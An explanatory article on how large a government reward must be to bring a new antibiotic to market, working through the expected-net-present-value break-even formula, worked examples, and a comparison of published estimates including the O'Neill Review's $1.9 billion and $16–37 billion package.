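# Estimating the reward size needed to bring forth a new antibiotic

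## Why a new antibiotic needs a reward

Antibiotics are medicines that kill bacteria or stop them from growing. Bacteria evolve defences against them (antimicrobial resistance, or AMR), and every use of an antibiotic gives resistant strains an advantage. Doctors therefore need new antibiotics from time to time. Few companies still try to develop them, because a new antibiotic usually earns less than it cost to develop, however much it helps patients. Governments have considered paying a reward to whoever brings a useful one to market, and published estimates of the right amount range from about $1 billion to nearly $5 billion per drug.

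### The death toll and the drugs in development

The most widely used count of deaths comes from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), by Mohsen Naghavi and colleagues in *The Lancet*. A death is "attributable" to resistance if the patient would have survived the same infection had the bacteria been susceptible to treatment. It is "associated" with resistance if a resistant infection played any part in it. Gotkine's *In 2021, More Than 1 Million Deaths Attributed to Antimicrobial Resistance* (2024) reports the study's estimate for 2021 as 4.71 million associated deaths, including 1.14 million attributable ones. News reports often mistakenly add the two figures together. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026), for example, lists more than one million deaths and then 4.7 million "others". Attributable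 deaths in 2021 were slightly below the 1.2 million of 2019, which the University of Oxford (2024) linked to social distancing during the pandemic. The forecast for 2050 is 1.91 million attributable and 8.22 million associated deaths.

These numbers come from models and may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*, from August 2026, describes a study that followed nearly 10,000 patients in 41 Asian hospitals for 28 days each. After adjusting for age, underlying illness and severity, the researchers found that resistance accounted for 19.8% of deaths from the infections they studied, against 10.5% in earlier modelling. This isn't enough evidence to double the world total, because the study covered only bloodstream infections caught in hospital and pneumonia in patients on ventilators, and it found little or no difference in mortality between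 resistant and susceptible infections in the high-income hospitals.

Few new antibiotics are being developed, and many of them differ little from existing drugs. The World Health Organization's *Antimicrobial resistance* page gives an October 2025 count of 90 antibacterial agents in clinical development, down from 97 in 2023. Only 15 qualify as innovative, and for ten of those there is not yet enough data to rule out cross-resistance, in which resistance to one drug also makes another less effective. Five of the 90 work against at least one bacterium in WHO's most urgent category. Since July 2017, regulators have approved 17 new antibacterials against priority bacteria, two of them from a new chemical class.

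Large companies have been leaving the field. The Access to Medicine Foundation (2026), a non-profit that assesses drug companies, found that the large research-based firms in its survey had 60 antimicrobial projects, down from 92 in 2021. Small companies do most of the remaining work. Of the companies doing preclinical work, the laboratory and animal studies that precede human trials, 90% have fewer than 50 employees.

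Some new antibiotics are still being approved. Express Pharma's *AMR Benchmark 2026* (2026) mentions two recent ones, gepotidacin and zoliflodacin, the first new oral treatments for gonorrhoea in decades. Gepotidacin also treats urinary tract infections, which about 150 million people get each year. Drugs for rare resistant infections in intensive care have a far smaller potential market, so they have trouble paying for themselves.

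### Why sales do not repay the work

Good medical practice is to keep a new antibiotic for patients whom older drugs cannot cure, since wide use would breed resistance to it. By contrast, when a company launches a better heart drug, both the company and doctors want it to be prescribed widely. *Incentives for New Drugs to Tackle AMR* (2017), from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, compares a new antibiotic to something in a glass case that is to be broken only in an emergency. The Incidental Economist's *Saving the world, one antibiotic at a time* compares the situation to Apple having to prove that all its earlier iPhones had stopped working before anyone could buy the latest one.

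Most patients do not need a new antibiotic, because generics, the cheap unbranded copies of medicines whose patents have expired, still cure most infections. A course of treatment is also short, often a week or two, so even patients who need the new drug buy little of it. The new drug often competes with generics to treat the same infections, which keeps its price down. This makes it hard for the developer to make up for low volume with a high price, as makers of drugs for rare diseases do.

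A new antibiotic's patent may also expire before the drug is widely needed. Patents normally last 20 years from filing, and developing an antibiotic takes more than ten, which may leave only a decade or so of protected sales. Resistance to the older drugs can take longer than that to spread. Once the patent expires, other manufacturers can copy the new drug, so its developer may earn little when hospitals need it in large quantities.

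A last-resort antibiotic is valuable even when it goes unused, just as fire insurance is in a year without a fire. Surgeons and cancer doctors can work more safely if the drug exists, whether or not any of their patients takes it. Årdal, Findlay and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revitalizing the antibiotic pipeline* that governments and insurers leave this benefit out when they assess what a new drug is worth. Their report is the final one from DRIVE-AB, a European research consortium of 16 public-sector partners and seven pharmaceutical companies.

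The American companies Achaogen and Melinta each brought an antibiotic for serious resistant infections to market, and each filed for bankruptcy in 2019. These bankruptcies are good evidence that the business model is an obstacle, because they came after the scientific work had succeeded. Fortier and Gold, writing for an awareness week in November 2026, go further and conclude from cases like these that science is not the obstacle. That goes too far, because Årdal and colleagues name scientific difficulty as one of two main causes of the poor pipeline, especially for Gram-negative bacteria, whose extra outer membrane keeps many drugs out. A reward cannot make the chemistry easier, but it can pay for more attempts, and the number of attempts needed is one reason the sums are so large.

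### Push, pull and delinkage

A push incentive, such as a research grant, is paid before a product succeeds, while a pull incentive is paid only once a product or result meets a stated standard. Governments already spend a good deal on push incentives. Årdal and colleagues cite an OECD estimate of about $550 million a year in grants for antibiotic research. They argue for adding pull incentives because grants lower the cost of reaching the market but don't change the market itself, so a company whose trials are fully funded still has to consider what it will earn afterwards.

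Grants and pull payments also put the risk on different parties. The public loses its grant if a grant-funded drug fails, while the developer and its investors bear the loss if a drug fails before earning a pull payment. The pull payment therefore has to be big enough to cover the failures as well as the success. The two kinds of funding can be combined. Outterson (2021), in *Estimating The Appropriate Size Of Global Pull Incentives For Antibacterial Medicines*, would subtract from the pull payment any grants that supported the drug's clinical development.

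Pull incentives also exist outside medicine. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* lists a fund of over $1 billion for carbon removal and British commitments to buy AI hardware and low-carbon concrete. It also lists the best-known case, a 2009 commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine.

Pull incentives for antibiotics take two main forms. A market entry reward is money the developer receives, in one or more instalments, after regulators approve a qualifying antibiotic. Under the DRIVE-AB design, the developer must also supply the drug, make it available where patients need it and discourage overuse. A subscription payment is a fixed yearly fee for access to an antibiotic, regardless of how much is used. The United Kingdom has run a subscription scheme since 2022, and the PASTEUR Act, a bill in Congress, would create one in the United States.

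Both forms aim at delinkage, which means making a developer's earnings depend less on how much of the drug it sells. Under partial delinkage, the developer receives the reward in addition to its income from sales. Under full delinkage, the reward replaces that income. OHE's *Incentivising New Antibiotics* describes a fully delinked subscription with a fee agreed in advance.

DRIVE-AB recommended partial delinkage, mostly for practical reasons. It leaves national pricing and reimbursement systems in place, it works with both public and private insurance, and two or three countries could pilot it fairly easily. Some members of the consortium objected that a company that still earns money on each dose has a strong reason to oversell, which spreads resistance. Full delinkage removes that reason, but it also removes the usual reason to make more of the drug when demand rises, since each extra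 dose costs the developer money and brings in none. The contract therefore has to require the developer to supply the drug.

### One drug under three arrangements

A hypothetical antibiotic, exemplacin, has ten years of patent protection left when it is approved. A course costs $10,000, and 14,000 patients a year need one. Sales come to $140 million a year, or $1.4 billion over the ten years, before manufacturing costs.

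Investors require a return, so money received later is worth less than money now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those ten years of sales are worth about $860 million on the day of approval. Suppose the developer needs income worth $1.8 billion on that day to justify having started. Ordinary sales would provide less than half of that, and a company that foresees the shortfall won't start development.

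A funder could pay the developer a market entry reward of $1 billion in full at approval and let it keep its sales income. Alternatively, the funder could replace the sales income with a subscription of $300 million a year for ten years, a nominal total of $3 billion.

| Arrangement | Ten-year total | Worth at approval | Worth at approval if use halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sales | $1.4 billion | $0.86 billion | $0.43 billion |
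| Partial delinkage: $1 billion at approval, plus sales | $2.4 billion | $1.86 billion | $1.43 billion |
| Full delinkage: $300 million a year, no sales income | $3.0 billion | $1.84 billion | $1.84 billion |

The "$1 billion reward" and the "$3 billion reward" are worth almost the same to the developer. Of the $2 billion difference, $1.4 billion makes up for the sales income that the subscription replaces. The other $0.6 billion compensates the developer for being paid over ten years instead of at the start. At a 10% discount rate, a developer would want about $163 million a year for ten years, or $1.6 billion in all, in place of $1 billion on the first day.

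The last column shows what happens if doctors succeed in using exemplacin sparingly and only 7,000 patients a year receive it. The partly delinked developer no longer reaches the $1.8 billion it needed, but the subscriber's fee does not change. Full delinkage moves the risk of low use from the company to the public payer, which is a good part of its appeal to developers.

Published figures also need care, because some rewards are paid on top of sales revenue and others replace the profit from sales. Årdal and colleagues cite the O'Neill Review, which the British government commissioned, for a reward of $800 million to $1.3 billion on top of sales. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs calls for $37bn UK funding to develop new antibiotics* reports that the same review proposed up to $3.5 billion per drug, instead of selling it at a profit. In a newsletter about his paper, Outterson (2021) gives a best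 estimate of $1.6 billion for a partially delinked reward and $3.1 billion for a fully delinked one. He warns against reading the first as the cheaper option, because it leaves out what buyers would still pay for the drug. He writes that earlier reports made that mistake, including two he co-wrote.

The value of a reward also depends on when it is paid, which a single figure may not show. DRIVE-AB's $1 billion would be paid as $200 million a year for five years. At a 10% discount rate, with the first instalment a year after approval, that is worth roughly $760 million on approval day. The Center for Global Development gives the example of a planned livestock vaccine reward that would pay out $952 million over its life. A funder who set the money aside early, in an account earning 2%, would need to commit $702 million. Either figure could be reported as the size of the reward.

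### Too small or too large

As Outterson puts it, "Underpay, and we risk failure; overpay, and we've wasted taxpayer money." For exemplacin, a $500 million reward on top of sales would leave the developer more than $400 million short, so the drug would not be developed. A $1 billion reward would be enough, and a $2 billion reward would bring the same drug at twice the cost.

In the example the threshold is known, but a real government doesn't know it. Companies know their own costs, but they gain by naming a high number. Årdal and colleagues also expect the sum needed to vary greatly from company to company, while a standard reward pays every qualifying drug the same. This makes the last few drugs very expensive. If $1 billion each would bring ten antibiotics to market, and an eleventh needs $1.5 billion, then raising the reward for all of them costs an extra $6.5 billion for one more drug.

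A pull incentive costs nothing if nobody claims it, but a government that starts with a low reward may still pay for antibiotics that were coming anyway. Drugs already close to approval can collect a reward that is too small to start any new project. The government would also be slow to learn that the reward was too small, because development takes more than a decade and the first drugs to claim a new reward will be ones that companies began before it existed. DRIVE-AB asked for a 20-year commitment partly because the results of any earlier evaluation would mostly reflect drugs that were already in development.

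## How the required reward is calculated

Drug companies use a standard calculation, expected net present value (ENPV), to decide whether to start a project. A project's ENPV is its future income minus its costs, each weighted by its probability and discounted to the date of decision. Under the rule Outterson gives, a company does not proceed if the ENPV is negative or if another available project has a higher one. Most published estimates of the reward reverse this calculation. An economist estimates the costs, odds and dates for a typical antibiotic, then solves for the payment that makes the project worth starting.

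### The formula

A simple version has two stages, early research and clinical trials, followed by launch:

ENPV = −C₁ − p₁C₂ / (1 + r)ᵗ + p₁p₂(S + R) / (1 + r)ᵀ

- C₁ is the cost of early research, which the company pays today.
- p₁ is the probability that early research produces a drug worth testing in people.
- C₂ is the cost of the trials, and t is the number of years until the company pays it.
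- p₂ is the probability that the trials succeed and regulators approve the drug.
- T is the number of years until launch.
- S is the value, on launch day, of all later income from sales after the costs of making and selling the drug.
- R is the reward, which the funder pays on launch day.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require.

The trial cost is multiplied by p₁ because a company whose early research fails never runs the trials. Income is multiplied by both probabilities, since it arrives only if both stages succeed. Setting the ENPV to zero and rearranging gives the break-even reward:

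R = (1 + r)ᵀ × [C₁ + p₁C₂ / (1 + r)ᵗ] / (p₁p₂) − S

The expression in square brackets is the expected cost in today's money. Multiplying it by (1 + r)ᵀ gives the amount investors would need back on launch day if every project succeeded. Dividing by p₁p₂ raises that amount so that each success also covers the cost of the failures. Income from sales reduces what the funder has to add.

### An invented drug

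Suppose early research costs $15 million now and succeeds 20% of the time. Trials cost $150 million in year 5 and succeed 40% of the time. The antibiotic launches in year 12, its sales are worth $200 million as of launch, and the discount rate is 10%.

The trials cost $93.1 million in today's money, and the company has a 20% chance of reaching them, so their expected cost is $18.6 million. Early research brings the total to $33.6 million. At 10% a year for 12 years, that grows to $105.5 million. Only 8% of projects reach the market, so each success has to bring in $105.5 million divided by 0.08, or $1.32 billion. Sales provide $200 million of this, and the reward has to provide the other $1.12 billion.

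The company spends $165 million on the drug that succeeds. On average, it takes 12.5 early projects and 2.5 sets of trials to get one approval, so spending per approval is about $560 million. The remaining $760 million or so is the return that investors require for waiting. Without a reward, the project would lose money even at a discount rate of zero, because its expected income is $16 million and its expected costs are $45 million.

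*Analytical Framework for Examining the Value of Antibacterial Products* (Sertkaya, Eyraud and colleagues, 2014) uses a decision tree to run the same calculation backwards from launch. With the reward, a successful launch is worth $1.32 billion. Seven years earlier, when trials begin, a 40% chance of that is worth $271 million, or $121 million after paying for the trials. Five years before that, a 20% chance of $121 million is worth $15 million, which equals the cost of early research.

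Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Change to the example | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| None | $1.12 billion |
| Discount rate of 15% | $1.80 billion |
| Early research succeeds 10% of the time | $1.71 billion |
| Launch in year 15 | $1.56 billion |
| Company decides only when trials begin | $0.53 billion |
| Grant pays half the trial costs | $0.75 billion |
| Five equal yearly instalments, starting at launch | $1.34 billion in total |
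| Investors see a 50% chance that the funder will pay | $2.24 billion |

The discount rate matters so much because the money is tied up for a long time. (The 15% row keeps sales at $200 million. A higher rate would reduce that figure too, so the true answer is slightly above $1.80 billion.) Discounting also explains why longer patents do little for a company at the start of preclinical work. Sertkaya and colleagues found that no patent extension alone could make any of the six types of antibiotic they studied attractive enough, because the extra sales come too late.

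Halving the success rate of early research raises the required reward by about half instead of doubling it, because a company whose early research fails doesn't have to pay for trials. The chance of success still affects the reward more than costs do. If the chance of success in trials falls by a tenth, the reward rises by $147 million, but if the trials cost a tenth more, it rises by $73 million. *Sizing A Market Entry Reward for the Development of New Antibiotics* (Evans, Meyer and Conti, 2024) found the same pattern with real data.

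A company whose drug is ready for trials has spent its research money and can't get it back, so a reward of $0.53 billion is enough for it to continue development. Evans and colleagues suggest smaller rewards for drugs that are already at a late stage when a scheme begins. This saves money, but only on drugs that companies started before the scheme. If investors expected the smaller reward for new drugs too, they would not fund the early research.

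The grant lowers the required reward by $365 million. The government also pays it for trials that fail, so at 2.5 sets of trials per approval it spends $188 million per success, seven years before launch. For investors who require 10% a year, that $188 million is equivalent to $365 million at launch. A government that borrows at 3% would value the same grants at only $231 million at launch, so they would look cheaper to it than paying the larger reward. Ferraro, Towse and Mestre-Ferrandiz (2017) warn in *Incentives for New Drugs to Tackle Anti-Microbial Resistance* that a company that receives the grant whatever happens has less reason to work hard, and that the government may lack the expertise to pick good projects.

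Evans and colleagues also warn that companies discount a reward they doubt they will receive. If companies see a 50% chance that a $1 billion reward will go unpaid, they treat it as worth $0.5 billion when deciding whether to invest, but governments may still end up paying the full $1 billion. Evans and colleagues give the example of the Superconducting Super Collider, a physics laboratory in Texas that Congress funded and then abandoned partway through construction.

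A break-even reward also doesn't guarantee a drug, because each project has only an 8% chance of success. Users of the Center for Global Development's sizing tool therefore choose how confident they want to be of getting at least one success. A 70% chance of at least one approval would require starting 15 independent projects like the one in the invented example.

### Requiring a minimum return

The internal rate of return (IRR) is the discount rate at which a project's ENPV is zero. In the example, a reward of $1.12 billion gives an IRR of 10%, and $1.80 billion gives 15%. Evans and colleagues choose a minimum IRR and find the reward needed to reach it. With ten yearly payments after approval, they find that an IRR of 6% requires $150 million a year, 11% requires $260 million, and 18% requires $500 million. They prefer 11%, for which the payments total $2.6 billion. They consider this roughly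 equivalent to a single payment of $1.8 billion at launch, although discounting the ten payments at 11% gives at most $1.7 billion.

They use this method partly because venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, judge investments by IRR. They also consider it less sensitive to assumptions than ENPV. That claim is harder to accept, because the reward that produces an 11% IRR is, by definition, the reward that brings the ENPV to zero at an 11% discount rate. Both methods require choosing a rate, and the total rises from $1.5 billion to $5 billion as the rate goes from 6% to 18%.

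Requiring the ENPV to be well above zero makes a bigger difference. Sertkaya and colleagues, writing for the US Department of Health and Human Services, set a threshold of $100 million at the start of preclinical work. They call the figure "somewhat arbitrary", though some experts they interviewed named it as the tipping point for smaller companies. In the invented example, the same threshold would raise the reward from $1.12 billion to $5.04 billion. Each extra dollar of ENPV at the start of preclinical work costs the funder $39 at launch, because of 12 years of interest and a 92% failure rate. If the company applied the threshold at the start of trials instead, the reward would rise from $0.53 billion to $1.02 billion.

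The argument for a threshold is that a company has a limited number of scientists and will put them on its best projects. *From discovery to preparedness* gives net present values of −$50 million to $100 million for a newly approved antibiotic, compared with $700 million to over $1 billion for a typical cancer drug. It cautions that the figures come from different years and models, so they show the direction of the gap better than its size. The argument against is that the discount rate already includes the return investors could earn elsewhere, so a threshold may count part of that return twice. A small company that knows only antibiotics also can't switch to cancer drugs, so break-even is a more reasonable target for specialist companies than for large ones with many kinds of project.

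### Where the real inputs come from

Human trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in more patients. In a Pfizer-funded briefing, Ferraro and colleagues compare several sets of estimates for antibiotics, including those of Sertkaya and colleagues, the O'Neill Review, and a then-unpublished analysis by Towse and colleagues. Evans and colleagues list the inputs to a later model, which WHO published in 2020.

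| | Sertkaya and colleagues | O'Neill Review | Towse and colleagues | WHO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical: cost, success | $21m, 35% | $11m, 17% | $19m, 35% | $15m, 37% |
| Phase 1 | $10m, 33% | $10m, 33% | $16m, 67% | $10m, 61% |
| Phase 2 | $10m, 50% | $26m, 59% | $54m, 46% | $26m, 46% |
| Phase 3 | $52m, 67% | $96m, 76% | $196m, 70% | $96m, 69% |
| Approval | $2m, 85% | –, 80% | $29m, 87% | $16m, 88% |
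| Overall success | 3.3% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Projects per approved drug | 30 | 50 | 15 | 16 |
| Years from preclinical work to approval | 10.1 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Studies and other costs after approval | $10m | $146m | $40m | $95m |

These are costs per project, before adding failures or interest. Ferraro and colleagues also list a 2010 estimate by Sharma and Towse that puts preclinical work at $242 million. That figure is far higher than the others because it adds the cost of all the failed projects to that of the one that succeeds. Per project, Sharma and Towse assumed about €14 million, or $18 million.

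**Preclinical costs.** Sertkaya and colleagues took their estimate of preclinical costs from a 2010 study by Paul and colleagues, who used data from the drug company Eli Lilly and industry benchmarks for medicines of all kinds. The estimate leaves out the basic research needed to find a target for the drug. DiMasi and Grabowski included that research in a 2007 study and estimated the cost at $59.9 million in 2005 dollars, based on 17 compounds at a biotechnology company.

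For **trial costs**, Sertkaya and colleagues relied mainly on interviews with experts and antibiotic companies. Companies benefit from giving high estimates, but the interview estimates were still well below the published ones. The best-known earlier source, by DiMasi and colleagues in 2004, used confidential data from ten companies and put the average phase 3 cost for anti-infective drugs at $137 million in 2000 dollars. HIV drugs, which are expensive to develop, raised that average.

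**Success rates.** Estimates differ most for preclinical work. IMS Health, a data company that the O'Neill Review commissioned, found that only 9.3% of antibiotic projects got through this stage, which brought overall success down to 1.5%. With those rates, the Review's estimate of the full cost per approved drug rises from $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion. Outterson also thinks earlier reports were too optimistic about preclinical success. For phase 1, experts interviewed by Sertkaya and colleagues justified a low rate of 33% by pointing out that resistant infections often need high doses, which can be toxic. A 2010 study of anti-infectives had found 58%. Evans and colleagues use newer rates, published in 2022 by BIO, the biotechnology industry's association.

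**Durations.** Sertkaya and colleagues, the O'Neill Review, and Sharma and Towse all allow 66 months for preclinical work. Paul and colleagues' study of drugs in general uses the same figure, so these estimates probably share a source. Total durations in the four sets that Ferraro and colleagues compare range from about 10 to 13.5 years.

**Manufacturing and post-approval costs.** Sertkaya and colleagues allow about $126 million for preparing samples, developing the production process, and designing and building a plant. This is more than twice the cost of all three trial phases for a skin-infection drug. The numbers come from a 2004 study of nine drug candidates at one large company. Outterson, who started from an internal Pfizer model, considers the manufacturing and post-approval costs in earlier reports unrealistically low. *Challenges and opportunities for incentivising antibiotic research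 and development in Europe* lists post-approval costs among the causes of several antibiotic developers' bankruptcies or heavy losses.

Sertkaya and colleagues assume that a new antibiotic will eventually win about 18% of the market for the infections it treats. At their market sizes, that share would mean peak sales of roughly $540 million to $1.45 billion a year. Evans and colleagues cite a study of antibiotics launched between 2010 and 2020 that found average global revenue of $46 million a year and a median of $16 million. A reward calculated from the older, higher sales forecasts would be far too small.

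**Required returns.** Sertkaya and colleagues used a discount rate of 11% in their main calculation. Their interviewees put the rate at 9% to 13% for large companies and 20% to 70% for small ones backed by venture capital. Evans and colleagues support a rate similar to 11% with a 2012 estimate of 10.5% for the drug industry's cost of capital and a long-run return of 11.5% for venture capital. They also cite surveys in which venture investors say they seek returns of about 20%, and industry estimates that life-science companies have recently earned only 4% to 6%.

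The highest of these rates probably don't belong in the formula. Evans and colleagues describe a fund that puts $20 million into each of five companies. Three fail, one returns its $20 million, and one returns $220 million after five years. The successful investment earns 62% a year, but the fund as a whole earns 19%. An analyst who uses 62% as the discount rate and also multiplies income by the chance of success counts the failures twice.

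A similar problem can arise with costs when failed drugs are counted twice. *A Refunding Scheme to Incentivize Narrow-Spectrum Antibiotic Development* uses a simpler formula without discounting. It assumes a development cost of $2 billion and a 10% chance of success, so a successful drug would need $20 billion of profit to break even. But published costs near $2 billion usually include the cost of failed drugs already, so dividing by the chance of success counts the failures again.

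Reports also reuse each other's inputs. The WHO model's costs for all three trial phases match the O'Neill Review's to the nearest $100,000, and Healthcare Economist (2021), a health economics blog, notes that the WHO report largely averages earlier estimates. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, a 2026 review, still gives a cost of $1.5 billion and a success rate of 1.5% to 3.5%. This reuse can spread errors. The appendix to Evans and colleagues' paper attributes a $210 million phase 3 trial to Sertkaya and colleagues, but that figure comes from a hypothetical drug Sertkaya and colleagues used to explain their method. Their actual figures range from $34 million to $101 million. Similar rewards across several reports are therefore weaker confirmation than they appear.

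### Why an average reward can miss

The cost of developing an antibiotic depends on the infection it treats. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that phase 3 costs $34 million and takes one year for skin infections, but costs $101 million and takes more than three years for pneumonia caught in hospital or on a ventilator. Ventilator cases are hard to define and diagnose, and a company needs many hospitals to find enough patients. A reward based on the average cost would overpay for the skin drug and might be too small to bring forth the pneumonia drug.

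Averaging the inputs makes this worse. Suppose half of all projects resemble the invented drug, with a 20% chance of early success, and the other half have a 10% chance. The first kind needs a reward of $1.12 billion and the second $1.71 billion, an average of $1.41 billion. An analyst who enters the average chance of 15% gets only $1.32 billion, because a drop in the chance of success raises the required reward by more than an equal rise reduces it. Either reward would be too small to bring forth any of the harder drugs and larger than the easier ones need.

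The uncertainty in the estimate for one type of drug can be larger than the differences between types. Sertkaya and colleagues' main ENPV estimates run from −$4 million for hospital pneumonia to $37 million for pneumonia caught outside hospital. When they varied the inputs together, the 90% range for drugs for pneumonia caught outside hospital ran from −$18 million to $330 million. Market size affected the result most, followed by the cost of capital and the time to market.

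A funder could pay different amounts for different drugs. Rex and Outterson, in *Market Entry Rewards*, propose a base payment of $200 million a year for five years, with additions for drugs that treat the most urgent bacteria, belong to a new chemical class or can be taken orally. An outstanding new oral drug against Gram-negative bacteria would earn 3.75 times the base. Because the scale is based on a drug's usefulness rather than its cost, the funder does not have to ask each company what it spent, but can still underpay for a useful drug that is unusually hard to develop.

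### Small companies and large ones

The small companies that do most antibiotic development depend largely on venture capital, according to Evans and colleagues. Large companies have cheaper capital and can absorb a failure, but they also have more profitable options. *A critical analysis of the review on antimicrobial resistance report* treats attracting small companies and attracting large ones as separate requirements for an incentive.

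At a 20% discount rate, the invented drug needs a reward of $2.82 billion, two and a half times what a company that requires a 10% return would accept. Governments may not have to pay that much, because venture investors often sell a company before its drug reaches the market. If investors who require 20% fund the early research, they need to sell each successful project for $187 million in year 5. A large company that requires 10% could buy the project, run the trials and break even with a reward of $1.44 billion.

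This depends on the small company finding a buyer. Without one, it has to finance the trials itself, then build a supply chain and carry out post-approval studies before it has much income. Reward instalments spread over ten years would arrive too slowly to cover these costs unless the company could borrow against them, and lenders would allow that only if they trusted the government to keep paying.

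## The O'Neill Review and other early estimates

Most early estimates for a new antibiotic lie between $1 billion and $2 billion. They come mainly from work that the American, British and German governments commissioned between 2011 and 2017. Some are estimates of the cost of developing a drug, and others are estimates of the payment a government should offer on top of the drug's earnings. Two reports can therefore differ by a billion dollars even when they use nearly the same data.

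### The 2014 model for the US health department

In October 2011 the US Department of Health and Human Services hired Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm, to study incentives for new antibiotics, vaccines and diagnostic tests. The Food and Drug Administration paid part of the cost. The study produced the decision-tree model by Sertkaya and colleagues, which values a project at the moment a company decides whether to begin preclinical work.

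The model's main estimates of what an antibiotic is worth to its developer were close to zero but highly uncertain. According to Pink Sheet (2014), a trade publication, the 90% range for a drug against hospital pneumonia ran from −$23.5 million to $126.7 million. For all six types of infection, the low end of the range was negative and the high end was above $100 million, the threshold Sertkaya and colleagues used for an attractive project. A company could therefore reasonably judge any of the six drugs to be either a good or a bad investment.

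The implied reward depends almost entirely on that threshold. With the model's average success rate of 3.3%, ten-year development time and 11% discount rate, raising a project's value by $1 at the start of preclinical work requires a reward of about $87 at launch. A hospital pneumonia drug has a starting value of −$4.5 million, so it would need a reward of about $390 million on top of sales to break even. Raising its value to the $100 million threshold would take about $9 billion. Even the most valuable of the six, a drug for pneumonia caught outside hospital, would need more than $5 billion to reach the threshold. These figures are rough because success rates and development times differ by infection. No government has considered paying such sums for one antibiotic, which is a good reason to doubt the threshold.

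The break-even figure is doubtful for a different reason. It relies on the model's sales forecasts, which were far above what antibiotics launched in the following years earned. The model's results for other products also suggest it was too optimistic about income. Sertkaya and colleagues put the private value of a rapid test for MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus, at $329 million, more than three times their threshold. Yet they write that companies had not taken up opportunities in rapid diagnostics. If the test were worth that much to a developer, companies should have been competing to make it.

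The health department later had the same firm study the market itself, in *Antimicrobial Drugs Market Returns Analysis* (Sertkaya, Franz and colleagues, 2022). The department's planning and evaluation office describes its wider work on these markets as a basis for policies that keep effective antimicrobial drugs available (ASPE, 2023).

### How O'Neill's team reached $1.9 billion

The British government's review of antimicrobial resistance, led by the economist Jim O'Neill, published its proposals for new drugs, *Securing New Drugs for Future Generations*, in May 2015. An accompanying spreadsheet put the cost of one new antibiotic at $1.9 billion. This is a capitalised cost, so it includes spending on failed projects and the return investors require while they wait.

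Applying the break-even formula to the inputs that Ferraro and colleagues list for the Review splits the $1.9 billion into four parts. A company would spend about $840 million on research and trials for each approved drug, most of it on projects that fail. Investors who require an 11% annual return would want about $710 million more, which brings the cost at launch to $1.55 billion. Studies after approval, including trials in children, add $146 million. The remaining $200 million or so presumably covers marketing, manufacturing and regulatory work, which the Review also counted.

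The same calculation works for the other sets of inputs. The table assumes that a company spends the money for each stage halfway through that stage.

| Per approved drug | Sertkaya and colleagues | O'Neill Review | Towse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, including failures | $0.87bn | $0.84bn | $0.92bn |
| Capitalised preclinical cost | $1.37bn | $1.13bn | $0.70bn |
| Capitalised cost of trials and approval | $0.32bn | $0.42bn | $0.88bn |
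| Total at launch | $1.69bn | $1.55bn | $1.58bn |

The total for Towse and colleagues matches their published figure of $1.581 billion, so the method is probably close to theirs. The totals leave out manufacturing costs and anything the company spends after launch.

All three totals fall within $140 million of each other, but their components differ much more. Preclinical work makes up 81% of the total with Sertkaya and colleagues' inputs and 45% with Towse and colleagues'. O'Neill's team assumed that projects are cheap but rarely succeed, while Towse and colleagues assumed that they are expensive but succeed three times as often. Combining Towse and colleagues' costs with the Review's success rates and times would give about $2.8 billion, and combining the Review's costs with Towse and colleagues' success rates would give about $0.75 billion.

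Some of this difference may come from how researchers count projects. A researcher who counts every brief laboratory effort as a project will record many cheap failures, while one who starts counting at a later stage will record fewer, more expensive ones. Both could be describing the same work, in which case it would be wrong to combine the costs from one with the success rates from the other. This explanation is less convincing for human trials, where everyone uses the same three phases, yet Towse and colleagues put the cost of a phase 3 trial at twice the Review's figure.

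The Review drew its inputs from eight sources. To test the effect of costs, it recalculated the total using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the costs in those sources, which gave $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion per drug. The total is much more sensitive to the cost of a preclinical project than to the cost of a phase 3 trial. An extra $1 million per preclinical project adds about $106 million to the cost of an approved drug, because a company needs about 50 such projects and pays for them years before launch. An extra $1 million per phase 3 trial adds about $2 million.

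### From one drug to a package of $16–37 billion

O'Neill's team wanted 15 new antibiotics every ten years. At least four were to be breakthroughs, meaning the first drugs of new classes. Two of the four would work against a broad range of bacteria, so that a doctor could prescribe them before knowing the cause of an infection. The other two would be targeted drugs, for use once a test had identified the bacterium. The remaining 11 could be improvements on existing classes.

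The 2015 report estimated that buying out the rights to all 15 drugs would cost $16 billion to $37 billion over the decade, or $1.1 billion to $2.5 billion per drug. A buyout is a form of full delinkage, so the payment has to cover everything the company would otherwise need to earn.

The upper figure of $37 billion is enough for that, because it comes to $2.5 billion per drug, which is the Review's high estimate of capitalised cost. It is also consistent with the press report of up to $3.5 billion for a single drug, since it would pay for four breakthroughs at $3.5 billion each and leave about $2.1 billion for each of the other drugs.

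The lower figure is harder to justify as a buyout, since $1.1 billion is well short of the team's estimate of $1.9 billion. Ferraro and colleagues noticed the mismatch and quote a passage in which O'Neill's team gives a lump sum of $1 billion to $1.3 billion to cover the average cost of developing a drug, including failures. Their comparison of published estimates lists this range as spending before any return on capital, and the reconstruction above supports that reading. Spending of $840 million, plus post-approval studies and the other costs around launch, comes to about $1.2 billion. The largest part of the difference between that and $1.9 billion is the $710 million return that investors require for waiting.

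A developer that received only the lump sum would wait more than a decade to get its money back and would earn no return, so the lump sum makes commercial sense only under partial delinkage.

The final report of May 2016 proposed a reward of $0.8–1.3 billion per drug. Fifteen such rewards would cost $12–19.5 billion, with a midpoint of about $16 billion. The final proposal is thus roughly the low end of the 2015 package, and O'Neill's team generally used the $16 billion total from then on. Årdal and colleagues treat the 2016 reward as an addition to sales revenue. Ferraro and colleagues thought the team might have meant this but found the report unclear.

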